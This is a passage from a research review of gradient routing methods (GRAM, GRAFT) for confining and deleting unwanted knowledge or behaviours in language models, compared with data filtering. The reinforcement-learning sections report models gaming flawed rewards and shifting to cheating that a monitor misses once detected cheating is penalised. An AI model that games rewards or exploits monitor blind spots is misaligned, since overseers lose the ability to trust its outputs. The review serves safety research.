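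Later experiments resolve some of these concerns. Selective gradient masking blocks updates to the kept parameters in every layer, and leakage in the bilingual models was small. The relearning test on Wikipedia removes much of Sanderson's worry about openly released models, at least for a small model. His objection about performance has held up, since masking reduced the model's general ability somewhat, while filtering improved it.

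*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison so far. Its method, GRAM, gives each sensitive subject its own module in every layer. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module, but updates the shared parameters only some of the time. The researchers tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With complete labels, GRAM and filtering gave similar results in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the researchers ran the two largest sizes only once. The gap between these models and an unfiltered one widened with scale, but larger models still did better on the removed subjects than smaller ones.

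They also removed the labels from half of the data in a test with 800 million parameters. After filtering, the model was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. With GRAM, it was as good as an ordinary model 60% of the way through. This supports the argument about imperfect labels in a more realistic setting, though the model trained with GRAM was still far from ignorant of those subjects. Part of its remaining ability is probably general skill with language, which helps a model predict text on any subject.

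GRAM also supports the argument about access, because its four modules give 16 combinations from one training run, and switching on several together did not harm performance. Roland and colleagues avoided repeated training without routing, by training a model on filtered data and then adding a LoRA adapter for each subject. This worked about as well as GRAM when labels were complete. But the adapters interfered with each other when several were active, and they did no better than filtering when labels were missing.

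The choice between filtering and routing therefore depends mostly on the labels. If a developer can find nearly all of the unwanted text, filtering is simpler and leaves more computation for everything else. A crude detector can often find that much if the developer accepts deleting too much, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Routing becomes more attractive when many examples are missed, or when deleting too much would remove a neighbouring subject the developer wants to keep.

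### Routing in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, label errors can also teach a model to cheat where it won't be caught. A developer may subtract reward whenever a monitor detects cheating, but if the monitor has a blind spot, undetected cheating becomes the highest-reward strategy left. *Gradient Routing* showed this in a toy world of 25 squares, where an agent could reach a right or a wrong target but the supervisor saw only some of the outcomes. With ordinary rewards and penalties, the agent learned to avoid the wrong target under supervision and to seek it out when it was nearby and unsupervised. When supervision was scarce, routing the two behaviours into separate modules and then using only the module for the right target worked much better than ordinary training.

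Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, extended the idea to language models that have already been through pretraining. Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original weights and adds two small adapters of equal size, one to keep and one to remove. Training then works as follows:

1. With both adapters on, the model answers each prompt several times, and the flawed reward function scores the answers.
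2. The monitor flags the answers it recognizes as cheating. Their reward stays the same.
3. Flagged answers update only the removable adapter, at double strength. All other answers update both adapters.
4. In between, the model practises on separate "anchor" tasks with the removable adapter switched off. Ideally, these tasks offer no way to cheat.
5. After training, the developer deletes the removable adapter.

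The doubling in step 3 makes up for the adapter that receives no update. Without it, detected cheating would grow more slowly than undetected cheating, and the monitor would in effect be changing the reward after all. The program normally judges an answer by comparing its reward with the average for the same prompt, but successful cheating raises that average and makes honest answers look poor. GRAFT therefore leaves flagged answers out of the average.

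The type of adapter also matters. Two LoRA adapters on the same weight matrix are both added to it, giving W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If each Δ could be any matrix, both would receive the same gradient from every unflagged answer, so they would tend to learn the same things. Ward and colleagues got better separation from small groups of extra neurons, each with its own inputs and outputs.

### GRAFT on three models

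The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles posed as coding tasks. The model could cheat in several ways, and the monitor detected only one of them. The table shows how often each trained model cheated in any way.

| Training method | Answers that cheated |
|---|---|
| None (the model before reinforcement learning) | 4.7% |
| Reward penalty for detected cheating | about 26% |
| Two adapters, one deleted, no routing | about 22% |
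| GRAFT | 1.6% |

The penalty eliminated the kind of cheating the monitor could detect, but the model switched to another kind. A developer who saw only the rewards and the monitor's flags would have thought this model was honest. The run without routing is the control needed for the problem in the two-weight example, and it shows that deleting an adapter was not enough. GRAFT also improved the model's ability to solve the puzzles honestly by about 16 percentage points.

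Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced cheating less than GRAFT did and left the model worse at the puzzles. But when only half of the prompts offered a chance to cheat, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both measures, so it may be the simpler choice in such cases.

This experiment provides little evidence about whether GRAFT can remove cheating that the monitor misses. Before the deletion, the model cheated on up to 38% of prompts, but in the way the monitor detected. Because this already earned the reward, the model had little to gain from discovering other ways to cheat, and they never became common.

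Six toy tasks with SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, provide a better test, because in some of them the model kept cheating in undetected ways throughout training. In one task, it earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor did not flag "indeed". Penalizing or filtering the flagged answers left a model that cheated almost entirely in undetected ways. GRAFT brought both detected and undetected cheating close to zero. The anchor tasks here were the same tasks with a penalty for flagged answers, so the result comes from both routing and penalties.

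Ward and colleagues then made the monitor miss more cheating, until it flagged only a tenth of what it could detect. GRAFT still led to less cheating than the penalty did at every flagging rate, but the model often performed worse on the task itself.

In the third experiment, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-32B on long coding sessions, half of which contained cheating. They flagged a random 20% of the cheating sessions. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks, with a prompt that told it to cheat. The model trained with GRAFT never cheated. The untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30% of the tasks, and a model trained without routing cheated on about 80%.

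GRAFT did better than a perfect filter. A filter can only stop the model from learning more cheating, and the untrained model already cheated when told to. GRAFT may have reduced this existing cheating in the way that a strong inoculation prompt can, with the kept adapter compensating for a removable one that cheats too readily. Nobody has tested this explanation. A model that never cheats even when told to is ignoring an instruction, which developers won't always want.

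The results without that prompt were much less clear. Models trained with most methods, including adapters without routing, cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the model trained without routing solved more tasks correctly than the GRAFT model. Each method had only one training run.

### Is it really absorption?

Ward and colleagues distinguish three ways GRAFT could limit what the kept adapter learns from undetected cheating. The model may try such cheating less often, as in the arithmetic puzzles. The removable adapter may make the cheating more predictable, so that each instance causes a smaller update, as in inoculation prompting. Or a larger share of each update may go to the removable adapter because it already has the relevant features. They use the term "absorption" only for this last effect. In the two-weight example, the protection came entirely from smaller updates, since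 every unflagged example still moved both weights equally.

The evidence for absorption in this narrow sense is mixed. *Beyond Data Filtering* measured the gradients in a bilingual model without masking. Spanish text produced much larger relative updates in the set-aside parameters than English text did, but the kept parameters received updates of similar size from both languages. This is hard to reconcile with the tiny leakage unless the direction of an update matters more than its size. Ward and colleagues saw no such strong separation in their toy tasks.

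GRAFT outperformed a method that first trains a removable adapter on flagged examples alone, then freezes it while the kept adapter trains on the rest. This suggests that making the trait predictable is not the whole explanation, though the comparison rests on one run per method. The distinction matters to developers when flagged and unflagged examples differ a lot, because features learned from the flagged examples may then neither predict the unflagged ones nor attract their updates.

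### What routing still needs

Routing tolerates missing labels if enough examples are flagged to establish the trait in the removable part, and if those examples resemble the unflagged ones. In most experiments on missing labels, researchers hid the labels at random, which guaranteed the resemblance. Real detectors miss particular kinds of example, usually the subtle ones. Roland and colleagues list these systematic errors as an open question. Ward and colleagues ran a harder test of GRAFT, using monitors with consistent blind spots, but in one toy task the model trained with GRAFT cheated about 60% of the time when they swapped the words that the monitor could and couldn't detect.

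The developer also needs some data that teach the useful skill without the trait. If every example teaches both, as in the insecure-code dataset, flagging them all sends both the skill and the trait into the removable part, while flagging none sends nothing there. Gradient projection was designed for that case. A version of this problem arose in a toy number-sorting task. The model came to cheat on every prompt, so there were no honest answers to reinforce, and GRAFT could not improve its sorting. A reward penalty did slightly better because it restored the incentive to answer honestly.

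Even with good data, useful skills can end up in the removable part because unflagged examples update both parts. The main protection is anchor training, in which the model practises with the removable part switched off. In the toy tasks, leaving this out reduced performance to nearly zero in two cases and below the untrained model in a third, but made no significant difference on the arithmetic puzzles. Anchor training needs a task with no opportunity to cheat, which may be hard to find in practice.

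Finally, the trait has to be separable from what the developer wants to keep. Cloud and colleagues saw entanglement as a reason to use routing. General biology may teach a model much of what it needs to make a biological weapon, so a filter would have to delete most of biology, whereas routing might confine a narrower ability to the removable parameters. They acknowledge that removing one ability may unavoidably harm another that depends on it, and claim only that routing could make the trade-off less severe. The Wikipedia results fit this claim, since removing biology still considerably weakened the model's knowledge of medicine and chemistry. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM but has not used it in its Claude models, warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either filtering or routing to separate them cleanly.
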